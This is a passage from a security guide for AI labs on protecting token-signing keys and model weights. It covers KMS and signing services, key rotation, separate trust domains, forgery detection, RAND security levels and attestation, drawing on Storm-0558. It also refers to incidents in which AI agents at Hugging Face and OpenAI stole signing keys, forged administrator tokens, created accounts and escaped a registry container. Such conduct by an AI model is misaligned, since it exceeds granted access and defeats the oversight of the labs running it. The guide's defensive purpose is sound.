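The `jti` claim is the token's unique ID. Each part of the token would hinder someone who had merely stolen a token, but none of them hinders the forger:

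| Part | How it limits a stolen token | What the forger does |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Only services that trust this issuer accept it | Copies the name from any genuine token |
| `sub` (subject) | The thief can act only as the account it names | Picks the most useful account |
| `aud` (audience) | Other services refuse it | Writes in the service to be attacked |
| `exp` (expiry) | It stops working within the hour | Makes another one every hour |
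| `jti` (unique ID) | Defenders can block this one token | Invents a new ID each time |
| Bound key, if there is one | The thief also needs the client's private key | Binds the token to a key of the forger's own |
| Signature | The thief cannot alter anything above | Signs whatever the claims contain |

Audience limits protect less than they appear to when the signing key itself is stolen. trackr.live first argued that a separate audience for each service would have limited the damage from Hugging Face's stolen key, but withdrew the argument because the agents could sign tokens for any audience.

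A verifier can still reject the forged token if it looks up each account's permissions in its own records. If the checkpoint store's records give no account permission to delete checkpoints, an attacker can't use any token to delete one. This protection is lost when the verifier reads permissions from the token, because the forger can write those too. For the most dangerous actions, the store can also require something the stolen key can't produce, such as a second person's approval.

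Verifiers can also limit what they trust each key for. The checkpoint store might accept the research cluster's key only for accounts in the `training` namespace and require administrators to log in through a different issuer. It would then reject the token above despite its valid signature. The forger could still pose as the upload job, but could only add checkpoints. Microsoft's email service failed to limit a key in this way in 2023.

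### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

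The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft replaced business-account keys automatically but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and only rarely. In 2021 a manual replacement contributed to a large cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March of that year. Microsoft had no system to alert anyone to old keys still in use, so verifiers still accepted the 2016 key more than two years later.

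A consumer key should not have given access to a government department's email. But customers had asked for a single address listing the public keys of both the consumer and business systems, and Microsoft had not adequately updated its token-checking libraries to tell the two kinds of key apart. The business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the two faults gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

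The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff had written a rule that compared the applications opening each mailbox with the usual pattern, and on 16 June the rule raised several alerts. It relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, and Microsoft could not reconstruct the missing entries. Investigators also lost time because forged tokens look much like stolen ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because it suspected the intruders had stolen tokens from them.

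Microsoft never established how the group got the key, and it had no logs that could settle the question. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, which the group could have reached through an engineer's account the group had taken over in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

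It is not known how the group obtained the key, so nobody can show that better storage would have stopped them. Either way, regular replacement would have made the key useless by 2023, and a proper check of the key's purpose would have protected the 22 organisations. A lab should therefore do both, even if it trusts its key storage completely.

The Board found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Amazon gives each user or role separate keys, derives narrower signing keys from them, and has the client sign every request, so each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair for signing requests. Designs like these avoid a single key that can sign for everybody.

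### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft moved its consumer and business token-signing keys into hardware security modules in 2024. According to TechTarget, the company's managed service now creates, stores and automatically replaces them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the consumer signing service now runs on confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the host computer's operators cannot read it. It also reports that a single hardened library now checks 90% of the business-account tokens used with Microsoft's own applications, which addresses the inconsistency that let the consumer key through.

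By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens to confidential computing. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes Azure Integrated HSM, key-protection hardware that is also meant for customers' cloud and AI workloads.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and the cause of the theft is still a guess. In 2025 the company wrote that the changes reduce the attack routes it "suspects" the group used. Its teams are also adopting a rule to keep security logs for at least two years. The Board had recommended keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. For the 2016 key, that would have meant logs covering about nine years. For keys that last a month, the two rules require keeping logs for nearly the same length of time.

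### Where to keep the key

A lab has roughly four options, from weakest to strongest:

| Where the key is | What an intruder on the issuer can get | What still works after the lab removes the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| A file or Secret object | A copy of the key | Any new forgery, until verifiers drop the key |
| The same, encrypted at rest | A copy of the key | Any new forgery, until verifiers drop the key |
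| A KMS or HSM | Any token, while the intruder can request signatures | Tokens already signed, until they expire |
| A KMS or HSM behind a signing service with rules | Only tokens that the rules allow | Those tokens, for up to an hour |

Encryption at rest makes no difference in this table because, as at Hugging Face, the system decrypts the signing key for anyone with permission to read it. This is still true if the lab supplies its own encryption key, which many cloud services allow.

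Moving a key out of a Secret object takes time. As a first step, trackr.live recommends giving the issuer its own namespace, its own machines and a dedicated service account, and raising an alert whenever anyone reads the Secret object or lists the objects in that namespace. The alert won't fire for an intruder with root on the issuer's machine, who can read the pod's copy of the key without going through the API server. The agents had root on several of Hugging Face's nodes, so a lab should also watch for unexpected logins to the issuer's machine and for programs opening the key file.

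#### Why a KMS is not enough

An intruder who takes over the issuer can't copy a key held in a key management service (KMS), but can use the issuer's permission to request signatures:

1. The intruder writes claims for an administrator, with an expiry date ten years away.
2. The intruder sends the encoded header and claims to the KMS, using the issuer's cloud role.
3. The KMS confirms that this role may use the key, signs and returns the signature.
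4. The intruder attaches the signature, and the token is ready to use.

A key management service (KMS) receives a string of bytes to sign, or with some algorithms only a short hash of them. It doesn't interpret the claims in a token, so it can't distinguish an administrator's token from an upload job's. Security engineers use the term "signing oracle" for a service that signs anything its caller submits.

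The KMS is still an improvement. The intruder can forge more tokens only while they have the issuer's permission, and the KMS can log every signature. The agents also couldn't have left the key in a cache for a different model to find, as they did at OpenAI. But revoking the permission doesn't cancel the ten-year token, so the lab would still have to retire the key.

If verifiers refused any token that lasts longer than an hour, the intruder could still prepare tokens with future issue times, one for each hour of the coming year. That would take 8,760 signatures, enough to stand out in the KMS log if someone is watching it.

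#### A signing service with rules

The strongest design puts a small program between the issuer and the KMS. Only this program may request signatures, and it checks each request against fixed rules first. For the research cluster, the rules might be:

```
caller      the cluster's API server
subject     the service account of a pod that is running now,
            in the namespace training or evaluation
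audience    checkpoint-store or package-registry
issue time  now, by the signing service's own clock
lifetime    one hour at most
rate        200 tokens a second at most
```

An intruder who controls the issuer can no longer get the `checkpoint-admin` token, a ten-year token, or a stock of tokens for next year. The intruder can still get a token for the upload job, because the rules must allow the issuer's normal work. Administrators' tokens need a separate route, preferably one where a person approves each request.

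Rules of this kind might also have stopped the first forgery at OpenAI, in which the registry itself signed an administrator's token for an agent. A separate service that refused administrator rights to any request based on the shared credential might have rejected the agent's request.

The signing service becomes the most valuable target in the system. It should run on its own machines, outside the cluster whose tokens it signs, and do nothing else. If it relies on the cluster's API server for the list of running pods, an intruder who controls that server can invent a pod and have a token signed for it. The lab also has to restrict who can edit the KMS key's permissions, because anyone who can edit them could grant themselves the right to sign and bypass the service's rules.

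### What it costs

When a key management service (KMS) holds the signing key, each new token requires a call over the network. A program with a local Ed25519 key can sign in well under a millisecond, while a call to a KMS usually takes several milliseconds or more. This delay hardly matters for a token that lasts an hour, but it can matter for a service that signs every request.

Providers also limit how many signatures a customer can request per second. A lab with 10,000 programs might need six signatures a second in normal use, but 167 if they all restart within one minute after an outage. The lab should compare its quota with the higher rate and have programs wait a random few seconds before retrying.

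When the KMS fails, the lab can't issue tokens, so new jobs can't start even while running programs still have valid tokens. A second region helps only if it holds a key that verifiers already trust.

Adapting software is often the most work in moving signing keys to a key management service (KMS). Most JWT libraries expect a private key in memory, so engineers have to write and maintain the code that calls the KMS. The Kubernetes API server normally reads its signing key from a file, though recent versions can call an external signer. Managed Kubernetes services may not offer customers that option.

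The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that ordinary hardware security modules (HSMs) may not handle the largest systems, and recommends isolated storage that releases as little key material as possible. One compromise is to keep a long-lived key in the HSM and use it each day to certify a new working key, which the signing service holds in memory. An intruder can copy the working key, but verifiers stop trusting it the next day.

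#### Ed25519 keys

Hugging Face's stolen key used EdDSA, a family of signature methods that includes Ed25519. Amazon's KMS now supports such keys, according to trackr.live, so a lab on AWS can protect one there without changing its signature method. Engineers have sometimes ruled out a KMS for these keys because they assumed cloud services didn't support them.

JWT software calls the signing method `EdDSA`. The matching option in Amazon's KMS is `ED25519_SHA_512`, which requires the message type `RAW`. A similarly named option, `ED25519_PH_SHA_512`, hashes the message first and produces signatures that standard JWT verifiers reject.

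Amazon's KMS also limits each message to 4,096 bytes, and with this method the message is the whole encoded header and claims. Encoding makes text about a third longer, so the original can be roughly 3,000 bytes at most. The upload job's token is far smaller, but a token that lists all of a user's groups could exceed the limit, so engineers should measure their largest token first.

A lab on another cloud should create a test key, sign something with it, and check the signature with its own verifiers before committing to Ed25519. The older signing methods RS256 and ES256 are more widely available.

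### Comparing tokens presented with tokens issued

A lab can detect forged tokens if the issuer records every token it makes and the verifiers record every token they receive, because a forged token will appear in the verifiers' records but not in the issuer's.

The record should contain the token's ID and a fingerprint of its header and claims. It doesn't need the token itself, which would be worth stealing. Suppose the checkpoint store receives these five requests in an hour:

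| Time | Token ID | Account named | Fingerprint on record | Fingerprint presented | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | a1 | `checkpoint-uploader` | 7c1e | 7c1e | Issued |
| 14:12 | a2 | `eval-reader` | 90bd | 90bd | Issued |
| 14:31 | k9 | `checkpoint-admin` | None | e44a | Forged |
| 14:40 | a1 | `checkpoint-admin` | 7c1e | 52f0 | Forged |
| 14:52 | a2 | `eval-reader` | 90bd | 90bd | Issued, but perhaps stolen |

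At 14:31 the forger used an invented ID. Comparing IDs alone would have missed the forgery at 14:40, because the forger copied the ID from a genuine token. The request at 14:52 came from an unfamiliar machine. The comparison can't detect a stolen token, because the issuer did make it, so the lab has to check where the request came from.

The issuer must save each record before it releases the token, or a fast program could present a genuine token before its record exists and set off a false alarm. The records also belong on a separate system where the issuer can add entries but not change them. Even then, an intruder who controls the issuer can add an entry for every token the issuer signs, so comparing tokens with the records won't reveal the intrusion.

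It also helps to compare the number of signatures the KMS logged with the number of tokens the signing service recorded. If the KMS logged 1,003 signatures in an hour and the service recorded 1,000 tokens, someone has to explain the other three. They may be harmless, for example if the network dropped a reply and the service retried the request, or they may mean that someone has gained permission to use the key directly. This comparison can't be used to detect signatures made with a key copied from a file, because the thief signs outside the KMS.

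#### Checking before or after access

Verifiers can check each token against a database of issued tokens before granting access, which blocks forged tokens instead of only detecting them. The Board reports that after a major intrusion in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to do this as far as possible. But every login then depends on the database. The Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, because they can't consult the provider's records.

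Comparing logs afterwards takes fewer resources and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but an hourly comparison may come too late to stop a fast intruder. A reasonable compromise is to look up tokens at the checkpoint store and the secrets store, where one successful request can do lasting harm, and compare logs every few minutes elsewhere. Log comparison can't detect forged tokens used at a service that doesn't send in its logs.

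Kubernetes already provides much of the necessary data. Its API server can log a service-account token's ID when it issues the token and again when a program presents it. Other verifiers, such as the checkpoint store, have to log the ID themselves.

#### Cheaper signs of forgery

Some cloud providers add private data to their tokens and treat a token without it as a possible forgery. The Board thinks Microsoft would probably have detected or stopped Storm-0558 if it had checked for tokens that didn't match the way it generates them. A careful forger can study genuine tokens and copy the pattern, so a token that passes the check may still be forged. Copying is harder if the issuer uses a second secret to compute the private data from the token's other claims, but the lab must then keep that secret somewhere that whoever stole the signing key couldn't reach.

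Forged tokens are easier to detect once a key is retired. After Microsoft stopped signing with the 2016 key, any new token signed with it had to come from the intruders. Microsoft's staff used this to trace the group's activity, and saw it try and fail to make new tokens. Verifiers can keep a list of retired keys and raise an alarm when a newly dated token is signed with one, which doesn't require a database of issued tokens.

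## Giving each cluster its own keys and rotating them

A lab can give each cluster its own signing key to limit how many clusters accept a stolen key, and replace the keys regularly to limit how long a stolen key works.

### What makes a cluster separate

The SPIFFE standard defines a trust domain as a set of identities that depend on one issuer and its keys. A cluster is a separate trust domain if it has its own issuer, signing key and administrator credentials, and none of its credentials work in another cluster.

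SPIFFE strongly advises using each key in only one trust domain. If production and staging (a trial copy of the system) share a key, every verifier has to check which of the two a token came from. A verifier that skips the check will let a staging program into production. Microsoft's email service lacked a similar check, so it accepted tokens signed with the stolen consumer key.

Managed Kubernetes services already provide much of this separation. Amazon's service gives each cluster its own certificate authority to sign certificates (AWS, *Rotate the EKS cluster certificate authority (CA)*) and publishes each cluster's public keys at a separate address (AWS, *Fetch signing keys to validate OIDC tokens*, 2026). Google's service for customers' own data centres generates a new key pair for each new cluster (Google Cloud, *Rotate KSA signing keys*).

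Clusters that look separate on a diagram can still share a service that gives an intruder a way from one to the other, like the connector at Hugging Face. A lab with an evaluation cluster and a training cluster could test for this as follows:

| Shared service | How it removes the separation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | One credential opens every cluster | Use the evaluation cluster's copy of the credential to list pods in the training cluster |
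| Artifact registry | One cluster runs what another has written | Upload a harmless package from the evaluation cluster and install it in the training cluster |
| Secrets store | Programs in one cluster can read the other's secrets | Log in as an evaluation program and request a dummy training secret |
| Build system | One deployment credential works everywhere | Use the evaluation cluster's deployment credential on the training cluster |

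If any of these attempts succeeds, the clusters are not separate. The attempts should also trigger alerts, because there is no reason for a credential from one cluster to appear in another.

A build system that issues identity tokens can link far more than one lab's clusters. The GitLab bug report *JWT signing keys should be rotated* warned that anyone with the code-hosting service's private keys could make tokens that give access to customers' cloud systems. It also noted that the public keys never changed.

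### Trying one cluster's token in another

An engineer can test the clusters' own tokens by requesting one in the evaluation cluster, with the training cluster as its audience, and sending it to the training cluster's API server. Errors 401 and 403 both deny access, but 401 means the server rejected the token, while 403 means it accepted the token and refused only the action. After a 403, the engineer should treat the clusters as one trust domain.

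A 401 doesn't prove that the two clusters use different keys. Kubernetes gives every service account a unique ID, and the API server checks the ID in a token against its own records. A genuine token from the evaluation cluster would fail this check even if both clusters used the same key, but someone who had stolen the key could sign a token with the correct ID.

The engineer should therefore compare the keys too. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-1393* has each API server publish all the public keys it accepts for service accounts. If the same key is on two clusters' lists, anyone who steals the private half can forge tokens for both. Some software deliberately allows this overlap. Sidero Labs, which makes an operating system for Kubernetes machines, documents a setting that lets a cluster accept service accounts from other clusters. Administrators may turn it on for a migration and forget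 to turn it off.

### What a shared key costs

Suppose a lab has eight clusters that share a key. A breach of any one exposes the key and compromises all eight. Giving each cluster its own key would limit the damage to the cluster that was breached.

```
separate keys:   8 × 0.05            =  0.4 clusters a year

shared key:      8 × (1 − 0.95^8)
              =  8 × 0.337           =  2.7 clusters a year
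```

The chance that all eight clusters get through the year without a breach is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The 5% is invented, so the ratio between the results is more useful than the results themselves. The result for a shared key is 6.7 times as high as for separate keys at 5%, 7.7 times at 1% and 4.2 times at 20%.

The calculation for the shared key assumes that breaches are independent, so that a breach of one cluster makes a breach of another no more likely. Real clusters often run the same software with the same settings, and one flaw may open them all. Separate keys also help less if a central issuer holds every one of them:

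| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 2.7 clusters | 34% |
| Separate keys | 0.4 clusters | Almost zero |
| Separate keys, and a 2% chance of a flaw that opens every cluster | 0.55 clusters | 2% |
| Separate keys in a central issuer that has its own 5% chance of a breach | 0.78 clusters | 5% |

In the extreme case, every breach comes from a common flaw, and all eight clusters are breached together in 5% of years. A lab then loses an average of 0.4 clusters a year under either arrangement, so separate keys provide no benefit. Most labs are somewhere in between, so they should expect less than the full benefit.

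### Planned rotation

In a planned rotation, the old and new keys both work for a while, so no program loses access. Suppose verifiers refresh their cached copy of the issuer's public keys every hour, and tokens last 24 hours.

1. At 09:00 on Monday, the issuer publishes the new public key beside the old one. It still signs with the old private key.
2. By 10:00 every verifier has the new public key, and the issuer starts signing with the new private key.
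3. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the last token signed with the old key expires. The lab removes the old public key from the published list.
4. By 11:00 every verifier has refreshed its cache again, and the lab confirms that all of them refuse the old key.

The rotation takes 26 hours, which is two cache periods plus one token lifetime. With one-hour tokens, it would take three hours. A cautious lab would make the first wait longer, in case a verifier misses a refresh. Duende Software's *Why Signing Key Rotation Matters in OpenID Connect and Duende IdentityServer* (2026) says this wait is often 24 to 48 hours.

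For the final check, shortly before removing the old key, staff can use it to sign one more 24-hour token, for an account with no permissions. An ordinary old token would not work, because verifiers would reject it as expired. Each verifier should return error 403 for the new token before the removal and 401 afterwards. The token should also set off the alarm for retired keys. Staff can then destroy the old private key.

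NVIDIA's *Per-Org JWT Signing Key Rotation* describes a system built for this procedure. The system stores up to two key pairs for each organisation, signs with only one of them, and keeps publishing the previous public key for a set number of seconds after a change. NVIDIA distinguishes rotating the signing keys from replacing the master key that encrypts the stored private keys. Replacing the master key doesn't change the signing keys, so a thief who already has a decrypted copy can keep forging tokens.

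#### How caches delay removal

Verifiers usually pick up a new key sooner than they drop a removed one. Microsoft advises applications to check for key changes every 24 hours, and also to fetch the key list when a token doesn't match any cached key, at most once every five minutes. Removing a key doesn't trigger this extra fetch, because tokens signed with it still match the cached copy.

In separate guidance for custom software, Microsoft recommends refreshing the key cache every hour and keeping each key for 24 hours. A removed key then normally stops working within an hour, but a verifier that can't reach the issuer may accept it for up to a day. This keeps logins working during an outage but also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key.

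SPIFFE lets the issuer suggest how often verifiers should refresh their key list, and recommends a short interval, such as five minutes, if the issuer suggests none. The example in its standard uses 28 days, which is too slow for revoking a stolen key. SPIFFE also numbers each version of the key list. If verifiers report the number they hold, staff can see which verifiers are out of date instead of assuming they all refreshed on schedule.

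### Emergency rotation

When someone has stolen the key, the lab can't wait for old tokens to expire, so it removes the old public key at once and starts signing with a new key. In the example above, a planned rotation interrupts nobody, but an emergency rotation also cancels genuine tokens and can lock out every program in the cluster until it gets a new token.

If verifiers refresh their cached keys hourly, the thief could still use the stolen key for up to an hour after its removal, so staff need to restart the verifiers or clear their caches. Under the SPIFFE standard, an issuer can also revoke all its earlier keys by publishing an empty list. Once verifiers fetch that list, they must reject every identity from that trust domain.

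Some managed services make an emergency rotation slower than administrators might expect. On Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, the old key for tokens used outside the cluster stays valid for 24 hours after a rotation, so a thief could keep using it during that time. Microsoft tells administrators who need to invalidate the key immediately to rotate twice and restart the pods that use these tokens. The restart is necessary because Kubernetes renews a pod's token on a timer, and removing a key doesn't trigger a renewal.

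The documentation for OKD, the open-source version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, describes the key rotation procedure on Amazon's cloud as disruptive. An administrator deletes the existing key, the API server creates a new one, and the administrator must immediately add the new public key to the published list. Until then, Amazon's services can't verify the new tokens. This order reverses the first two steps of a planned rotation, so some authentication failures are likely even when nothing has been stolen.

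### During a long training run

With separate keys, a lab can rotate each cluster's key at a time that is safe for that cluster. If all eight clusters share a key, they have to change together, so the date depends on the cluster with the most fragile job.

Suppose one of the eight clusters is running a 30-day training job. The lab could rotate the evaluation cluster's keys first, since a failed test there is easy to repeat, and then do one cluster a day, leaving the training cluster for last. By then, staff will have carried out the procedure seven times and found most of the programs that can't handle a key change.

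On a cluster that the lab runs itself, the Kubernetes API server reads its keys from disk when it starts, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-740*, so changing them requires a restart. Microsoft's *Service Account Key Rotation* gives instructions for such clusters and warns that a cluster with only one API server will have none running during the restart. Running pods continue, but Kubernetes can't replace one that fails until the server is back. The best time to restart is just after the training job has saved a checkpoint.

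If a cluster has several API servers, staff can restart them one at a time. They should add the new public key to every server in a first round of restarts, then change the private key in a second round. Otherwise one server could issue tokens that the others reject.

Programs also have to load their new tokens. An answer on Amazon's support forum, *eks and iam oidc provider and token expiration*, says that reloading the token every five minutes or so is often good enough, and that recent versions of the standard Kubernetes libraries do it automatically. A training job that never uses a token, because a separate job uploads its checkpoints, needs no change, even in an emergency.

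Other secrets can be harder to replace in a running program. A program that reads a secret from its environment at startup keeps the old value until it restarts, so the old secret has to remain valid until then. Hugging Face has software that can restart a program automatically when one of its secrets changes, but its engineers preferred to redeploy by hand because they wanted precise control under heavy traffic.

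Administrators should also check what a rotation command replaces. Microsoft's *Certificate rotation in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* describes a command that replaces all of a cluster's certificates and recreates every node and its disks, with up to 30 minutes of downtime. Using it during a training run would stop the job and could destroy any checkpoint stored only on those disks.

### Would rotation have stopped the reuse at OpenAI?

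OpenAI dates the theft of its registry's signing key to 08:46 UTC on 13 July, and different agents used the key again on 19 July. To prevent the later use, rotation would have had to remove the key from every verifier within about six days of the theft.

The worst time for a theft is just after a key comes into use, because the thief then has the whole interval until the next rotation, plus the time that verifiers go on accepting the old key. With 24-hour tokens and hourly caches, that extra time is 25 hours. If the theft could come at any point between two rotations, the results are:

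| Interval between rotations | Longest that a stolen key works | Chance that it is dead within six days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 days 1 hour | 100% |
| 4 days | 5 days 1 hour | 100% |
| 7 days | 8 days 1 hour | 71% |
| 30 days | 31 days 1 hour | 17% |
| 90 days | 91 days 1 hour | 6% |

Any rotation interval under about five days would certainly have been short enough. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service replaces its private signing keys every seven days, according to AWS, and Microsoft's does so every three months. Both are sensible defaults for limiting the damage from a theft that nobody notices for a year, but neither can be relied on to stop a thief who returns within the week.

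Even daily rotation can be useless if old keys remain valid for too long. LoginRadius, which sells login software, lets an old key verify tokens for 60 days after a rotation unless someone revokes it by hand. OpenAI's registry may have had a worse version of this problem, because on 9 July it had issued anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. If the same key signed them, OpenAI would have had to keep that key valid until July 2027 after a planned rotation or cut those tokens off early. Fast rotation therefore requires short token lifetimes.

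Rotating the key would still not have been enough, because the flaw that the agents used to steal it stayed open until 20 July. If the old key had stopped working, the agents could have run code in the registry again and copied the new one. The file that exploited the flaw was in a public account outside OpenAI, and staff began clearing that account only after the alert on 19 July.

A forged administrator token also lets its holder create ordinary accounts, which keep working after the key is rotated. An agent created such an account on 19 July at 16:48, and responders deleted it about eight hours later. Some of that day's other attacks, such as the escape from a registry container, didn't depend on the signing key.

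Frequent rotation would have made the stolen key harder to reuse. If the cached key had no longer worked, the agents on 19 July would have had to repeat the theft, giving OpenAI another chance to notice. But OpenAI had missed the first theft, so fixing the flaw and putting an alarm on the key file would each have helped more than rotating keys more often.

### Many keys or one well-guarded key

A single signing key is easier to guard than one per cluster, because the lab has only one signing service to run, one log to watch and one rotation to rehearse. With eight clusters and monthly rotation, the lab has to carry out 96 rotations a year, and shared services such as the checkpoint store have to recognise eight issuers.

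A shared key also compares better with separate keys if the clusters can't expose it. Suppose the key is in a hardware security module behind a signing service, with a 1% yearly chance that someone gains control of both. The average loss is then 0.48 clusters a year, slightly more than the 0.4 for separate keys. This holds only if the signing service lets each cluster request tokens for itself and no other. If all eight clusters can use a key management service to sign anything, an intruder in one can forge tokens for the rest, and the average loss is 2.7 again.

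The 1% is a guess, though, and if it were wrong the lab would lose all eight clusters at once. Separate keys give some protection against mistakes in the signing service's rules. SPIFFE recommends one key per trust domain for a similar reason, to avoid verifier errors that it calls "subtle (yet catastrophic)".

People are also more willing to rotate a key that serves only one cluster. If a single key serves every cluster, a failed rotation can stop them all, so staff learn to avoid rotating it. Microsoft, for example, stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage.

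A verifier can recognise eight issuers fairly easily. Microsoft recommends that a cache have room for ten to 1,000 keys. SPIFFE's federation standard lets each trust domain publish its public keys at an address where the others can fetch them, so no private key has to move. The verifier must still check each token against the keys of the issuer named in it. If it puts all the keys in one list, any cluster can sign tokens in another's name.

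For most labs, the best choice is to give each cluster its own key and keep every key in a key management service. *KEP-740* makes this practical on Kubernetes by letting the API server use an external signer, and easier rotation is one of its stated aims. A lab that can't automate rotation may do better to start with two or three trust domains than with eight keys that nobody maintains. Evaluation would then be in a separate domain from training and from customer services.

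### How a badly run rotation shows

Most mistakes cause error 401, and the timing helps to identify the cause:

| What staff see | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Some verifiers refuse new tokens for up to an hour | The issuer started signing with the new key too early |
| Many programs fail soon after the old key's removal, then recover | The lab removed the key before the last tokens had expired |
| A few programs fail a day after the switch and don't recover | They read their token once, at startup |
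| One outside service refuses every new token | Someone copied the old public key into its settings by hand |
| No errors, but the old key is still on the published list | Nobody finished the rotation |

The last mistake is the most dangerous because users have no reason to complain. The new key works, the rotation is recorded as done, and a thief can still use the old key. A simple program can fetch every cluster's key list each day and raise an alarm if an old key is still there two days after the switch, or if the list hasn't changed since before the last scheduled rotation. The GitLab bug report describes doing this kind of check by hand, fetching the list from time to time and finding the same keys. Verifiers that hold their own copies also need the test token, because the published list can be correct while a cache is months out of date.

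## Keeping model weights safe after credentials are stolen

A thief can copy a model's weights faster than most credentials expire. At 10 gigabits a second, copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes, less than half the life of a one-hour token. Short lifetimes and regular rotation therefore do little to protect the weights once a thief has a working credential that can read them. A lab also needs protections that work even when the thief's credentials are valid.

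### Who reads the weights

Suppose a lab trains a two-terabyte model for 100,000 steps. Like the developers of K2-Horizon, it keeps a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and stores each one in two places. It then puts the finished model into service. It might end up with these copies:

| Reader | What it does with the weights | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training and recovery programs | Save checkpoints and reload them after a failure | 40 |
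| Inference servers | Load the finished model to answer customers' requests | 100 |
| Evaluation programs | Load the versions under test | 5 |
| Researchers | Fine-tune the model or study its internal workings | 10 |

A thief needs only one of these 155 copies and will look for the one with the weakest protection. Controls on the storage system don't protect copies kept elsewhere. *Security*, a May 2025 talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, mentions that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

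### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use five levels that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, sorted attackers by their resources, and listed the measures that should stop each group from stealing weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

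| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and a log records each use |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, staff log in with hardware security keys, and the lab tracks every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use interfaces that make copying hard, and several people approve each new copy |
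| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights stay in a physically separate setup, and hardware limits how much data leaves it |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network or in special hardware that cannot release them |

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. In 2024 it judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

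The events of July 2026 make the levels harder to apply. RAND associates large stocks of previously unknown flaws with the state groups that SL4 is meant to stop, but OpenAI's agents found several such flaws in a few weeks. A lab that chose SL3 because it worried mainly about criminals may need to reconsider. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, and proposes a US national effort to reach SL5.

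The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a draft standard for SL5, the top security level, in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

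The design has a network with no outside connections. Smaller "weight enclaves" within it hold the weights and the few systems that must read them directly. Most research happens on the rest of the network.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate security levels for research know-how. A thief can sometimes pick up this know-how from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so barriers that rely on the size of the weights don't protect it.

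### A separate key for each checkpoint

Like the encryption of Hugging Face's Secret objects, ordinary storage encryption doesn't stop a thief whose credentials can read the file. The lab has to separate permission to fetch the file from permission to decrypt it:

1. When a training job saves a checkpoint, it creates a new random key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. A key management service encrypts this checkpoint key with a master key, and the job stores the result beside the checkpoint.
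3. A program that needs the checkpoint downloads both and asks the service to decrypt the checkpoint key.
4. The service checks whether this program may open this checkpoint, logs the request and returns the key.

An attacker who steals only the storage credential gets two terabytes of encrypted data they can't read. If they also copy a checkpoint's key from a machine's memory, they can decrypt only that checkpoint. They could decrypt all 20 checkpoints if those shared a key.

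The lab can rekey by replacing either the master key or a checkpoint's own key. Replacing the master key is quick because the lab has to re-encrypt only the checkpoint keys, which are a few dozen bytes each, but it doesn't protect against a thief who already has a checkpoint key. To protect against that thief, the lab has to encrypt the whole checkpoint again with a new key and delete the old copies. Neither kind of rekeying helps once a thief has both a checkpoint and its key.

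### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

A key service that checks only a token will release the checkpoint key to anyone who has stolen the token. Attestation adds a check on the machine. As the machine starts, a chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the record with a key built in by the manufacturer. The key service compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the checkpoint key so that only a protected area of that machine's hardware can decrypt it. A thief who uses a stolen token on another computer can't produce an acceptable record.

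Running programs in such a protected area is called confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step for protecting weights. RAND's conditions are that the protected area runs only signed code that the lab has audited, that this code outputs only the model's response, and that the hardware resists physical attack. In 2024, graphics processors with this feature did not meet the last condition.

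Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers' security claims still exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to design into a chip, so labs have to ask for them long before they need them.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that its users are honest, so an intruder may be able to combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or that the lab combine small operations into larger ones and check those for leaks.

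### Approval by two people

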